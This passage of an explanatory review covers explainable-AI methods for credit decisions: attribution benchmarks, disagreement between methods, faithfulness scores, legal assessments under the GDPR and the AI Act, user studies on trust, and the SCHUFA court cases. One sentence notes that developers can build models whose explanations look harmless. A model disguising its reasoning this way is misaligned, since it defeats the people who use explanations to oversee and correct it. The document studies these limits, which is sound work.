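Another kind of test uses artificial images, where researchers know which pixels matter because they drew them. In the XAI-TRIS benchmark, a network has to tell T-shaped from L-shaped blocks on a noisy background. The correct explanation consists of the pixels that belong to the shapes. *Precision* is the fraction of a method's highest-scoring pixels that lie within the shape, counting as many pixels as the shape covers. If a shape covers four pixels, and three of the method's four highest-scoring pixels lie within it, precision is ¾. Another score measures how far the highlighted importance would have to move to match the shape, so it penalises near misses less than distant ones.

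Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, compared 16 attribution methods on this benchmark with edge detectors, random numbers and the image itself, none of which use the network. In earlier work on the same benchmark, edge detectors had sometimes beaten the attribution methods.

Precision fell when neighbouring background pixels were correlated. A network can then use the background around a shape to subtract noise from the shape, which makes the background pixels suppressors, like the travel refunds in the income example. The best techniques for removing the correlations before training brought the average scores almost back to their level with uncorrelated noise, but the improvement varied between methods. These techniques also require training a new network on the altered data, so they cannot repair explanations of a network already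 in use.

### Watermarks and brightness

In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues reported that an attribution method called LRP had exposed a network that recognised horses partly by a photographer's watermark. This became a well-known example of an explanation revealing what a network had learned. In their *Feature salience* experiments, Clark and colleagues asked whether LRP would have highlighted the watermark even if the network had not relied on it.

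They trained networks to distinguish 4,800 photographs of cats from 4,800 of dogs, under three conditions:

- The watermark was on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped to identify dogs.
- It was on half the images of each animal, so it was useless as a clue.
- It was on none of the training images.

The networks in the first group did use the watermark. Their accuracy fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on images where the watermark no longer indicated a dog (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

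Clark and colleagues then applied five attribution methods to the same test images with and without the watermark. The area received about as much importance per pixel as the rest of the image when the watermark was absent, and about twice as much in all three groups when it was present. Depending on the method, the presence of the watermark accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation in the area's importance. Whether the watermark had been a useful clue in training accounted for only 2% or 3%. An edge detector produced a similar pattern without using any network. The methods therefore mainly followed salience, meaning how much something stands out visually.

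The researchers also reversed the numerical coding of the images, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels instead of bright ones. The pictures were the same and the networks were about as accurate, but some methods now gave the watermark less importance than the rest of the image. This may be partly because Integrated Gradients usually compares an image with a reference image made up entirely of zeros, which is black in one coding and white in the other. A user who sees only the finished map cannot tell whether the reference was black or white.

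In another experiment with 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, four of the five methods gave brightness more importance in brighter images, whether or not brightness had helped the network in training.

Some of the highlighting may have been justified. The networks trained without watermarks became slightly less accurate when one appeared, so it affected their outputs. Those trained on the evenly distributed watermark may have used it as a suppressor. Clark and colleagues also ignored whether attributions were positive or negative, although the 2018 randomisation test had shown that signs can change when the visible pattern does not. They tested only one type of network, with the methods' default settings. But someone who wants to know whether a network has learned a shortcut needs a method that clearly separates the first group from the second, and none of the five did.

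### When methods disagree

A company that wants to explain its own model usually cannot plant a shortcut in it, but it can compare several explanation methods. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same output, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One had seen two explanations of the same loan refusal disagree on whether bankruptcy counted for or against refusing.

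Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. Because the methods' numbers mean different things, the researchers compared which features each method ranked highest, in what order, and with which sign.

- **Tables.** For a neural network trained on seven facts about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings for some of the defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger for credit data with 20 features.
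- **Text.** For news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the 11 most important words in the same position.
- **Images.** LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely (a rank correlation of 0.90) when they scored whole regions of a photograph. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

The researchers showed data scientists conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, the data scientists used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do.

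Disagreement between methods does not prove that any particular one has failed, since they may measure different things. Agreement is even weaker evidence of whether the methods work. For the refused loan, LIME with a narrow neighbourhood and SHAP with an already refused reference both gave income and debts a score of 0, so an applicant who consulted both might conclude that neither mattered.

Schuster and Boge still consider agreement between methods worth having, as long as each method also gives similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for different ones. They accept that consistent explanations can all be wrong. Developers can also produce agreement deliberately. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement as something to control during training. This may make a model easier to work with, but it does not show that the explanations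 have become more accurate.

### Scoring explanations by removing features

The most common way to score an explanation of a real model is to remove the features the explanation ranks highest and measure how much worse the model's predictions get. The worse they get, the higher the explanation's "faithfulness" score. Removing a feature might mean blurring a patch of an image or replacing a value in a table with an average.

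Testers who removed one feature at a time would rate both income and debts as unimportant to the loan refusal, because changing either alone would not reverse it.

Suppressors cause a different problem. Take the earlier applicant who received €3,200, including €1,200 in travel refunds, and whose income the model correctly put at €2,000. Suppose a tester replaces each value in turn with the reference person's (€4,100 in total, €100 in refunds):

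- Replacing the refunds gives 3,200 − 100 = €3,100, an error of €1,100.
- Replacing the total gives 4,100 − 1,200 = €2,900, an error of €900.

The test therefore ranks the refunds above the total, although refunds alone carry no information about income. SHAP gave the same ranking because it also works by replacing features, yet under the test this agreement would count as evidence that SHAP is right. *Explainable AI needs formalization* describes this as a limitation that explanation methods share with the scores used to judge them.

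Removal also creates unnatural inputs. A network's output may change because its training data contained no blurred patches, not because the patch covered something important. Testers can avoid this by retraining the network without the removed features, but then they are testing a different network. The scores also rank explanation methods differently, so a developer can choose a score that favours their own method.

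### A definition of correctness for each purpose

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe and colleagues trace these problems to researchers designing an explanation algorithm first and then looking for uses for it. The inventors of LIME, for instance, never defined which features it should highlight, so whatever LIME highlights counts as important by definition.

They propose that researchers instead start by finding out what a particular group of people needs to know, then turn that into a precise mathematical problem, and only then design a method and test it. Different needs lead to different problems. A regulator may want to know whether sex unduly affects a hiring model. A doctor may want to know whether a model relies on features with no biological relevance. A developer may only want to know which features the model uses, so that the rest can be dropped. A list of the features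 in use answers the developer's question but not the regulator's, because a hiring model might use sex only to remove its influence from other features.

For applicants who want to change a decision, researchers have worked out such a definition. It specifies the smallest set of real-world actions that would change the model's output, given how the features affect one another. In the income example, it would take into account that lower refunds also lower the total. Writing the problem down also revealed its main difficulty. Solving it generally requires complete knowledge of the causal relationships between features, which people rarely have.

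A formal definition may not capture what an applicant or a regulator wanted to know, and no proof can establish that it does. Haufe and colleagues therefore want people from several professions to agree on the definitions. Even so, a precise definition makes the disagreement visible. People can argue about whether a lender should report actions or thresholds, but they can't judge whether "income: −½" is correct until someone says what it is supposed to measure.

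### True to the model or true to the data

Defenders of attribution methods can reply that many of these tests judge an explanation of the model by what it reveals about the data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) distinguish between explaining the model and explaining the data for two versions of Shapley values.

Suppose a lender's model scores applicants by income alone, but each file also lists income tax, which is always 20% of income. One applicant earns €2,000 and the average is €4,000, so the two features must divide a difference of −€2,000. The *interventional* version replaces one feature while leaving the other alone. Changing the tax has no effect on the score, so income gets −€2,000 and tax gets 0. The *observational* version takes into account what each value reveals about the other. A tax of €400 implies an income of €2,000, so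 the two features share the difference equally, with −€1,000 each.

Chen and colleagues used two tasks to compare the interventional ranking of features, which is true to the model, with the observational ranking, which is true to the data. In the first, they trained a model on real loans and changed each applicant's highest-ranked features to average values. The predicted risk of default fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking. The second task was to find which genes determine how patients respond to a drug. The researchers took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated the drug response from 40 of them, so they knew the right answer. The observational ranking found more of the 40.

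Specialists still disagree about which version should be standard. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites one group that recommends the interventional version for almost every use, because the other treats association as causation. A group working on risk management objects that the interventional version runs the model on impossible cases, such as someone with a high income who pays almost no tax.

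For a refused applicant, being true to the model matters more, because the lender has to explain the procedure it applied, which did not use the tax. The reply therefore answers much of the complaint about suppressors, at least for this purpose. It does not justify Guided Backpropagation, whose maps stayed the same when the model's weights were replaced, or a method that highlights a hospital tag almost as strongly in a network that does not rely on the tag.

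### From test cases to real models

A single clear failure refutes a general claim about a method. If a method cannot distinguish networks that learned a shortcut planted by researchers from networks that did not, a hospital has no good reason to rely on it to find shortcuts that nobody suspects.

Success on a test case supports a much narrower conclusion. Planted shortcuts are usually strong, and many are easy to see, while a real network may combine hundreds of weak clues. Clark and colleagues warn that artificial signs of disease added to medical scans often stand out from the surrounding tissue, so a method that only follows contrast could score well. Developers can also build a model so that its explanations look harmless, and a method's good record on other models would not show this.

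A lender could choose a rule, train a test model on its own data to follow that rule, and reject any explanation method that failed to recover it. If a method passed, the lender would still need to check it on the model that makes the decisions. For the refused applicant, it could change the income and debts in her application as the explanation suggests and run the model again.

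## How legal experts and users judge explanations

An explanation method can recover a known rule in tests and still produce explanations that lawyers consider inadequate or applicants cannot use. Fresz and colleagues concluded from legal texts that existing methods do not fully provide what the law requires. Other researchers have shown explanations to legal experts, scored methods against the AI Act, or run experiments on users.

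### Legal experts review a refused loan

*The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) asked GDPR experts to act as a bank's internal legal consultant and review explanations meant for customers the bank had refused. The researchers contacted about thirty experts, nine of whom completed a questionnaire, and held six follow-up interviews of about half an hour each.

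The researchers trained a random forest on German loan records from the 1970s to score applicants to an imaginary bank. They converted marks to euros and replaced telephone ownership with electric car ownership. One refused applicant wanted to borrow €1,282 for furniture or equipment. This applicant was 32, unemployed and renting, with no current account and less than €100 in savings. The model gave the applicant a risk score of 0.68, and the bank lent only to people who scored below 0.5.

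Every expert saw a SHAP chart for the whole model and two of three explanations of the individual refusal. The three were another SHAP chart, several different counterfactuals found by DiCE, and if-then rules produced by LORE.

| Explanation | What the experts saw | Can the applicant use it to contest the refusal? | Can the applicant use it to check that the refusal was lawful and fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
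| Global SHAP (9 experts) | Each feature's average contribution across applicants | No | No |
| Local SHAP (8 experts) | How the applicant's features moved the score from an average of 0.30 to 0.68 | Evenly split | Mostly no |
| DiCE (6 experts) | Two altered applications that the model would approve | Yes, by a small majority | No |
| LORE (4 experts) | A rule with five conditions behind the refusal, and one change that would reverse it | Half no, half undecided | Opinions varied |

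DiCE's first altered application gave the applicant an overdrawn current account and at least three dependants, and its second gave the applicant an overdrawn account and a guarantor. Both may be accurate about the model, but it would be bad advice to tell an unemployed person to open an account, overdraw it and take on dependants. One expert doubted that a counterfactual people cannot act on counts as an explanation. Another thought DiCE would please customers by showing them how to qualify next time, but did not see how it could help them detect discrimination. The problem with LORE's rule was that it required a value above 0.50 for the current account without converting that into euros.

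The experts also wanted to know what data the bank had used to train the model, how much each feature weighed in the result, and what score counted as high risk. Several asked for plain written text instead of charts, or alongside them. In two interviews, experts argued strongly that the bank should add a justification. One interviewee complained that most of the explanations lacked "the lines of argumentation that you would want to make as a person". This supports Górski's view that applicants need legal reasons as well as a technical account. But one expert held that an explanation is not meant to establish lawfulness.

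State and colleagues could not say that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. They found that the experts judged compliance mainly by whether an explanation would let people exercise their rights. By that standard, DiCE did best on contesting a decision, although it failed on lawfulness. The researchers designed the study before the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, in which the CJEU suggested explaining how far different data would have changed the result. DiCE provides roughly that information.

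Each expert reviewed explanations for two applicants whom the model had classed as high-risk, one correctly and one wrongly. The experts' answers hardly differed between the two applicants. This is not very surprising, because all four explanations describe how the model reached its score, and a model can reach a wrong score in the same way as a right one.

Each method received only four to nine answers, so the differences between methods in the table are weak evidence. The experts came from the researchers' own professional network, most were academics, and State and colleagues acknowledge that some of their questions were leading. They also told the experts to assume that the bank's explanations were truthful, which an applicant cannot do. The general complaint is better supported, since it came up for every method and in both the questionnaires and the interviews. Several of the experts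 found the explanations hard to follow, even though they specialise in the law on automated decisions.

### Scoring methods against the AI Act

*A mapping of technical and legal desiderata of explanations* (Bringas Colmenarejo, State and Comandé, 2025) compares technical requirements for explanations with legal ones. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) builds on that approach to rank ten methods that at least 10 of 30 recent surveys had covered.

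The three researchers first rated each of the ten methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties, grouped under faithfulness, robustness and complexity. ChatGPT, running OpenAI's GPT-4o model, produced the initial scores. The researchers checked these against the published literature, reread it to settle disagreements, and changed every score. The final ratings are therefore their own judgments, and they only compare the ten methods with each other. A 5 does not show that a method does well by any outside standard.

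A legal expert among them then worked out which properties each part of the AI Act requires. A mandatory property has a weight of 1, a preferable one 0.75 and a partly required one 0.5. For Article 86, which entitles people to an explanation of a decision about them, five properties count:

| Property (weight) | SHAP | DiCE | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness: includes no irrelevant features (1) | 5 | 5 | 2 |
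| Faithfulness: leaves out no relevant features (1) | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Robustness: stable under small changes (1) | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Robustness: hard to manipulate (0.5) | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Complexity: uses few features (1) | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| **Score for Article 86** | **0.80** | **0.67** | **0.40** |

The score is the average of the three groups, divided by 5. SHAP has 5 for faithfulness, 4 for robustness and 3 for complexity, which gives an average of 4 and a score of 0.80. DiCE averages 4 for faithfulness and 4 for complexity, but only (1 × 1 + 0.5 × 4)/1.5 = 2 for robustness, because it may produce different counterfactuals each time it runs.

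SHAP also came first for the Act's two other sets of duties:

| Duty under the AI Act | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining a decision to the person affected (Article 86) | SHAP, 0.80 | Anchors, 0.68 | RuleSHAP, 0.67 |
| Instructions and human oversight (Articles 13 and 14) | SHAP, 0.84 | RuleSHAP, 0.70 | PDP, 0.65 |
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | SHAP, 0.76 | RuleSHAP, 0.73 | PDP, 0.70 |

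Anchors looks for a short if-then rule that nearly always gives the same output as the model. RuleSHAP uses SHAP values to build a set of such rules, and PDP plots the model's average output as a feature varies. Sovrano and colleagues excluded methods that do not fit a duty at all. For instance, PDP describes the whole model, so it cannot explain why one person was refused.

Sovrano and colleagues state that these scores are not proof of compliance, because the ratings are qualitative and a method's performance depends on how carefully someone uses it. No court or authority has said what score would be enough, so SHAP's score of 0.80 does not mean that it meets 80% of Article 86's requirements. Sovrano and colleagues also write that the score can be read as a percentage of regulatory alignment, which makes this less clear.

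The ranking also depends heavily on the ratings. SHAP received full marks for leaving out irrelevant features and including all the relevant ones. But Létoffé and colleagues showed that exact Shapley values can miss a feature that guarantees the output and credit an irrelevant one. If both of SHAP's faithfulness ratings were 3 instead of 5, its score for Article 86 would be 0.67, just below that of Anchors. The ranking held when Sovrano and colleagues shifted the legal weights by up to 0.2, but that test does not show how it would respond to different ratings.

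They left out how an organisation presents an explanation, reasoning that the law mainly regulates its content. So none of the seven properties measures whether a person can understand an explanation or act on it. This helps explain why SHAP leads their ranking even though the experts in State and colleagues' study were evenly divided on whether its local chart would help anyone contest a refusal. The ranking can help an engineer decide which methods to try first, but an organisation would still have to find out what its customers can do with the explanations.

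### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Tests on users are uncommon. State and colleagues cite a survey that found that researchers had evaluated only 20% of XAI methods with user studies. When researchers do test an explanation on people, they may call it helpful for very different reasons. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that her income was too low and her debts were too high. She might:

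- like the explanation, because it is short and clear
- feel that she understands how the lender decides
- be able to predict what the model would do with other applications
- get the refusal overturned if it was wrong.

None of these guarantees the others. She may feel she understands the lender's rule and still wrongly predict that a higher income alone would be enough. She also does not need to understand the model to notice that the lender recorded her income incorrectly and have the decision corrected.

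In *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction*, Reinhard and three co-authors (2026) reviewed 107 experiments on how people respond to explanations. They searched 20 journals and conferences in information systems and human-computer interaction, selected 74 of the 853 papers they found, and added 33 by following citations. They arranged the outcomes in a chain, in which an explanation affects people's perceptions, such as how much they trust or understand a system. These perceptions affect how people respond, for example by relying on the system's advice, and their responses have consequences, such as better performance or more errors found.

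Reinhard and co-authors conclude that researchers still lack a clear account of how the links in this chain connect. A study that measures trust therefore cannot show whether people found more errors. Reinhard and co-authors also call for research on long-term effects, which matter for someone who deals with the same bank for years.

### Predicting the model and feeling that one understands it

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether more faithful explanations make people better at predicting a model's behaviour. They recruited 200 people in the UK and the US with at least a bachelor's degree.

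Each participant saw a series of jagged curves and had to predict whether an AI would put each one in class A or class B. The researchers had generated the curves at random and added a peak for class A or a valley for class B somewhere along each one. The added peak or valley was hard to spot because the random curves already had ones of similar size. A heatmap highlighted the part of the curve that the AI had supposedly used, but participants had to work out that the peak or valley there decided the class. There was no actual AI, so the researchers knew the right explanation exactly.

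Baer and colleagues split the participants into four groups and shifted the heatmap by a different amount for each. After practising on 20 curves with feedback, participants predicted the class of 20 more without feedback. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Overlap between the heatmap and the decisive part of the curve | Average correct predictions | Participants who named the right pattern |
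|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Participants did clearly worse with 70% or 55% overlap than with a perfect heatmap (100%). The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. The researchers could rule out a performance drop of ten percentage points or more between 70% and 55%, probably because participants were already close to guessing. An XAI developer who raised a method's faithfulness from 55% to 70% in a similar task would improve its benchmark score without helping users.

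Even in the group given a perfect explanation, only 23 of 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 answers right, and many others did little better than chance. Of those 23, 12 named the pattern, 9 described a wrong one, and 2 reported none. The other 11 may have learned to use the heatmap without working out the rule, or they may have found the rule hard to put into words.

Participants also rated the explanations and their own understanding. Of those shown a perfect heatmap, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. So did 40% of those whose heatmaps had 70% overlap and 37% of those with 55% overlap, although nobody in these two groups got more than 75% of the answers right. People who rated an explanation highly in one respect, such as its level of detail, usually did so in the others too (the correlations were between 0.65 and 0.83). But no rating had an average correlation above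 0.24 with the number of correct predictions. In this experiment, people who liked an explanation also tended to feel that they understood it, but neither response was a good guide to whether they could predict the AI.

The task was deliberately artificial so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. A loan applicant, who knows that income matters, might do better with a poor explanation than the participants did, or might miss its errors because it sounds plausible. Every group saw heatmaps, so the experiment cannot show whether the inaccurate ones misled people or just failed to help.

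### Trust in explanations and in the decisions behind them

Explanations can make people trust a system more without making them better at judging it. Baer and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which people who saw explanations relied more on an AI's decisions, whether or not those decisions were correct. In other studies, even incorrect explanations increased trust. But some researchers found that nonsensical explanations reduced trust, and others found that explanations helped people reject bad advice.

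Wrong explanations can also do lasting harm. Baer and colleagues describe an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues in which people classified buildings by architectural style with the help of an AI. Those who had received incorrect explanations did worse when they later classified buildings by themselves.

ResponseSource's press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (November 2026) describes a study of trust by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. The researchers asked 859 adults in the UK to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some participants were told how the AI worked, others were told how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest received no explanation.

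On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable averaged 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. The intention to appeal averaged 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 among people who learned how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those who learned how it had reached its recommendation. The researchers attribute 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and higher trust to a feeling of being respected.

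If feeling respected produces most of the trust, a polite but unfaithful explanation might produce about as much trust as a faithful one. The participants could not tell whether the imagined ruling was right, so their lower intention to appeal could mean either that explanations spare people hopeless appeals or that they discourage people with a good case. Discouraging people with a good case would defeat the CJEU's purpose in recognising a right to explanation. Because the ruling was imagined, the study also measured only what people thought they would do.

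### Contesting a decision

Researchers can easily ask people at the end of any experiment how much they like an explanation or feel they understand it. Testing whether people can predict what a model will do takes more work, but Baer and colleagues and several others have done it. There is hardly any evidence on whether explanations help people contest decisions successfully. State and colleagues asked experts whether applicants could contest a refusal, and the Dublin researchers asked people whether they would appeal, but neither study followed anyone through a real challenge. Court cases don't provide this evidence either, because *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* was about obtaining an explanation, not about whether refusing the phone contract was a mistake.

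Researchers could test this directly by giving people a set of loan refusals, some containing a planted error such as a wrong income or an unlawful criterion, and varying the explanation that came with each. Participants would decide which refusals to challenge and on what grounds, and a trained reviewer who did not know where the errors were would rule on the challenges. A useful explanation would lead to more successful challenges to the faulty refusals without a similar rise in challenges to the sound ones.

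## What companies have told people who asked

Court files and consumer complaints contain examples of what companies send people who ask for an explanation. Some of the best-documented examples concern SCHUFA, the German credit bureau in the CJEU's 2023 ruling.

### SCHUFA's letters of 2023

In 2023 SCHUFA sent letters to four people who later sued it for a better explanation. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) describes the letters, based on the judgments. SCHUFA listed the data it held on each person and every score it had passed to its customers in the previous twelve months. For each score it gave the date, name, value, rating level and estimated probability that the person would meet their obligations. It also gave a risk rating for each type of data, such as past payment defaults, credit activity in the last year and length of credit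 history.

*Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) reports one of the four cases in more detail. SCHUFA's letter to the man, from October 2023, included a "base score" of 20.22%, which SCHUFA says it calculates only to inform the person concerned. The probabilities it had sent to the same bank ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, and SCHUFA did not explain why. The range need not be a mistake, since SCHUFA calculates different scores for different purposes and a person's data can change within a year. But the man could not tell from the letter whether either was the reason.

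SCHUFA rated the types of data from "++" to "–", which amounts to a crude feature attribution. A reader can see which types of data SCHUFA viewed favourably, but not how it arrived at each rating or how much each type counted. The refused loan applicant would be in the same position if the lender wrote only "income –, debts –".

### The Federal Court of Justice on the four letters

In October 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to disclose the weights of the criteria that influenced the man's score "most strongly", and to explain how informative the score was. It did not require SCHUFA to reveal the algorithm. SCHUFA appealed, and on 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, set aside the orders against SCHUFA in all four cases and sent the cases back to the Dresden court.

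SCHUFA therefore won, but mainly because the Dresden court had considered it irrelevant whether the score significantly affected the person scored. The GDPR entitles people to an explanation of a score only if it did. The Federal Court of Justice held that a score has such an effect only when a third party relies heavily on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. This means that nobody has a right to an explanation of the base score if SCHUFA never passes it on.

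Applicants can rarely see how a bank reached its decision, so the Court made it easier to prove that a score was decisive. They need to show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that an unfavourable decision followed around the same time. Courts will then presume that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA casts doubt on it. Six higher regional courts had demanded more proof. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, calls the Court's approach the "lightning and thunder rule", with the score as the lightning and the refusal as the thunder.

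The Court also set out what SCHUFA must tell people who meet this condition. Ratings from "++" to "–" are not enough. SCHUFA has to explain the criteria behind each rating and how it weighs the types of data against each other. It also has to address obvious puzzles, such as widely differing scores. In line with the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling, the Court did not require SCHUFA to disclose the formula or every step of the calculation, but it did not accept SCHUFA's general objection that explaining the ratings in this way would reveal a trade secret.

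The Dresden court must now establish, for each score, whether SCHUFA sent it to a company, whether an unfavourable decision followed, and whether SCHUFA can rebut the presumption. The claimants have to reword their requests, because the Federal Court of Justice found both "most strongly" and "how informative" too vague. It added that the GDPR gives people no right to information about how scientifically sound a scoring model is, so they can find out how SCHUFA weighed their data but not whether those weights predict repayment well.

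Hubrig objects that the ruling reduces the right of access to a way to limit damage after the event. Someone who wants to understand their score before applying for a flat must wait until they have been turned down. However, the GDPR itself ties this information to decisions that significantly affect a person, so her objection applies to the legislation as much as to the Court.

### Seven years for one explanation

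The Administrative Court in Wiesbaden, which had referred OQ's case to the CJEU, decided it in November 2025. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that OQ applied to TeamBank for a €5,000 loan in July 2018. SCHUFA gave her a score of 85.96%, which TeamBank classed as "significantly increased to high risk", and the bank turned her down. If we read the score as a probability of repayment, about one in seven such borrowers would default. But SCHUFA had no record of her missing a payment, and she had kept up with a mortgage.

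When OQ asked for the reasons, SCHUFA sent her a standard list of the types of data it uses and referred her to explanations on its website. It also pointed out that people who apply for this loan default more often than other borrowers. That may explain why TeamBank had a stricter scoring model made for it, but it does not distinguish OQ from any other applicant.

The Wiesbaden court required SCHUFA to explain her own score. SCHUFA must identify the data it actually used and rank the factors by their influence on the score, starting with the strongest. It must also explain how different data would have changed the result, whether her neighbourhood played a part, and why 85.96% counted as a high risk. It may keep its formulas and the make-up of its comparison groups secret.

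SCHUFA must also explain why the data it used help to predict repayment. This requirement is hard to reconcile with the Federal Court of Justice's later view that the right of access does not cover a model's scientific soundness. SCHUFA could perhaps explain in general terms why late payments are a warning sign without publishing statistical tests, but neither ruling makes the boundary clear.

OQ first asked for an explanation in August 2018, and the court's ruling in November 2025 still did not give her one. The court ordered the data protection authority of the state of Hesse to act against SCHUFA, let the authority decide how, and allowed an appeal. By then SCHUFA had announced that it would replace its scoring system.

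### A score that people can add up themselves

According to Huertas's *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*, SCHUFA introduced its new method on 17 March 2026. The old system could draw on more than 250 factors. The new one has twelve criteria, each worth a published number of points, and the score is the total. Rudin recommends this kind of model.

People still complained. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations, analyses cases that people brought to advice centres between March and May 2026. Some could not find out why their rating had dropped when the system changed but their finances did not. One man received a general explanation that did not answer his specific questions. Another wrote to SCHUFA in early April and had heard nothing by early May.

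These people were asking why the new model rated them lower than the old one had, and a list of points doesn't answer that question. To answer it, SCHUFA would have to explain the old model as well. Räz thought this kind of contrast between models deserved more attention.

Other people understood the new criteria and objected to them. One complained of losing points for changing providers to save money, and a 22-year-old objected that the system penalised him for the short credit history normal at his age. A third, who had learned that moving house affects the score, asked, "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" A more detailed account of the calculation would not satisfy them, because they want a justification for the criteria.

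Knowing the criteria can help people find errors, but they may still have trouble getting them corrected. One man wanted SCHUFA to correct its record of how long he had lived at his address. SCHUFA would do so only if he supplied an official certificate, which he would have to pay for, and it did not tell him where its own figure came from.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders in the United States to give reasons to applicants they refuse, whether or not a model made the decision. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB revisits adverse action notice requirements when using artificial intelligence* (2023) quotes its requirement of a "statement of specific reasons for the action taken". According to the official commentary, those reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or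 scored". Both this wording and the CJEU's "actually applied" require explanations to be faithful.

The regulation comes with a sample form. It lists 23 reasons and leaves room for one more, as JD Supra's *CFPB Issues Guidance on Credit Denials* notes. Lenders call such standard phrases reason codes, and they need a procedure for choosing the right ones. If a score consists of points, a lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with a benchmark and report the largest shortfalls. Suppose a lender uses three factors:

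| Factor | Applicant's points | Maximum | Shortfall | Average of approved applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 40 | 20 | 32 | 12 |
| Debts | 15 | 25 | 10 | 24 | 9 |
| Time in current job | 5 | 35 | 30 | 8 | 3 |

If the lender reports two reasons, it will name time in current job and income when its benchmark is the maximum, or income and debts when its benchmark is the average of approved applicants. Both lists describe the points correctly, but the applicant would learn about her debts only from the second. SHAP involves the same choice of benchmark. A model that combines many decision trees has no fixed points for each factor, so the lender would first need a method such as SHAP to calculate each factor's share, and any error in those shares would carry over into the notice.

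Converting factors into standard phrases can also introduce errors. If a model scores how often people change their electricity supplier and the form has no phrase for this, a lender might tick the closest one. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, addressed this problem in two policy statements. According to Krieg DeVault's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents*, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) states that lenders who base refusals on complex algorithms, including AI, still have to meet the notice requirements. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) adds that lenders may not rely on the sample reasons if these do not accurately and specifically identify why they refused someone.

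Industry lawyers objected in Covington's *CFPB Circular on AI Credit Denials at Odds With Existing Law* (2023) that the regulator had issued the second circular without public input and that the circular reflected hostility to new technology. But the circular's central point was already in Regulation B, under which a lender failed to meet the notice requirement if the reasons it ticked on the form were not the factors it had actually used.

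The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars among the many documents it withdrew on 12 May 2025. The withdrawal removed the regulator's interpretation but did not amend Regulation B. It therefore does not permit lenders to tick a false reason, but they no longer have a current CFPB statement on how the rule applies to complex models.

### Why the explanations were poor

SCHUFA usually gave secrecy as its reason for withholding details, and for years this had legal backing. Blasek (2025) cites a 2014 ruling by the Federal Court of Justice that SCHUFA's formula, weights and comparison groups were trade secrets that took priority over people's interest in transparency. That ruling applied an older German law, and the same court's 2026 judgments have made secrecy a much weaker justification.

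Another cause is that no single company has all the information. Hubrig describes how banks and SCHUFA sent refused applicants back and forth for years. SCHUFA cannot see how much weight a bank gives its score, and the bank does not know how SCHUFA calculated it. TeamBank maintained that the score was only one of many things it considered, including income and existing debts. The new presumption helps people obtain SCHUFA's part of the explanation, but not the bank's. Even a perfect account of OQ's 85.96% score would leave out how TeamBank used it.

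The vagueness of the law also contributed. In 2020 the Hessian data protection authority decided that SCHUFA's standard information was sufficient for OQ. Five years later the Wiesbaden court, relying on two CJEU rulings, reached the opposite conclusion about the same provision. Even judges struggled to specify what an explanation should contain. The Federal Court of Justice found parts of the Dresden court's order too imprecise.

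There is less evidence that technical limits were to blame. German law required SCHUFA to use a scientifically recognised statistical method, and Blasek gives logistic regression as an example. Logistic regression multiplies each factor by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. A company that uses it can easily calculate which factors lowered someone's score most. SCHUFA had also rated each type of data for its letters, so it could have explained how it reached those ratings. A lender that used a random forest or a neural network could more plausibly blame technical limits.

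### How typical these cases are

SCHUFA answers about 320,000 credit inquiries a day, according to PPC Land, but the rulings described here concern five people. People who receive a satisfactory explanation have no reason to sue, and a company can avoid a judgment by giving a better answer once someone complains. Published cases therefore probably make disclosure look worse than it usually is. They also leave out everyone who never asked, or who gave up after the first letter. The vzbv report has the same limitation, because the advice centres selected particularly striking cases, and vzbv states that these don't show how common such problems are.

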